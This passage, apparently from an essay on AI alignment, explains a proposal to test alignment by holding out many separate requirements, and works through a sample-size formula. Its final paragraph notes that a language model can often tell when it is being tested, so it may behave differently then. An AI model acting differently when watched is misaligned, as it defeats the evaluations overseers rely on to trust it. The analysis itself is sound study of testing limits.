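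Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose measuring this problem with the tools researchers already use for capabilities. Their example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. One model can have a lower average loss than another because it predicts the exact path on wide, empty roads slightly better, yet be much worse at avoiding hazards, which are rare. They suggest that developers write many separate requirements, each with its own data, loss and threshold for acceptable performance, so that doing better on empty roads can't make up for hitting an obstacle. Developers would train the model on some requirements and test it on others it hadn't seen.

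They also calculate how much testing this takes. For a simple method, the number of new requirements is

N = 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε²

where ε is the acceptable error in the estimated gap between training requirements and new ones, and δ is the chance of exceeding that error. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, developers need about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 examples in total. Even that is a loose standard. The gap measures squared violations on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model could miss every threshold by 0.3 and have an average squared violation of only 0.09.

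The guarantee covers only requirements drawn from the same population, so it doesn't apply to situations that nobody thought to include. It also holds only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Brown and Young's agents couldn't tell a test maze from any other, but a language model can often tell when it is being tested.
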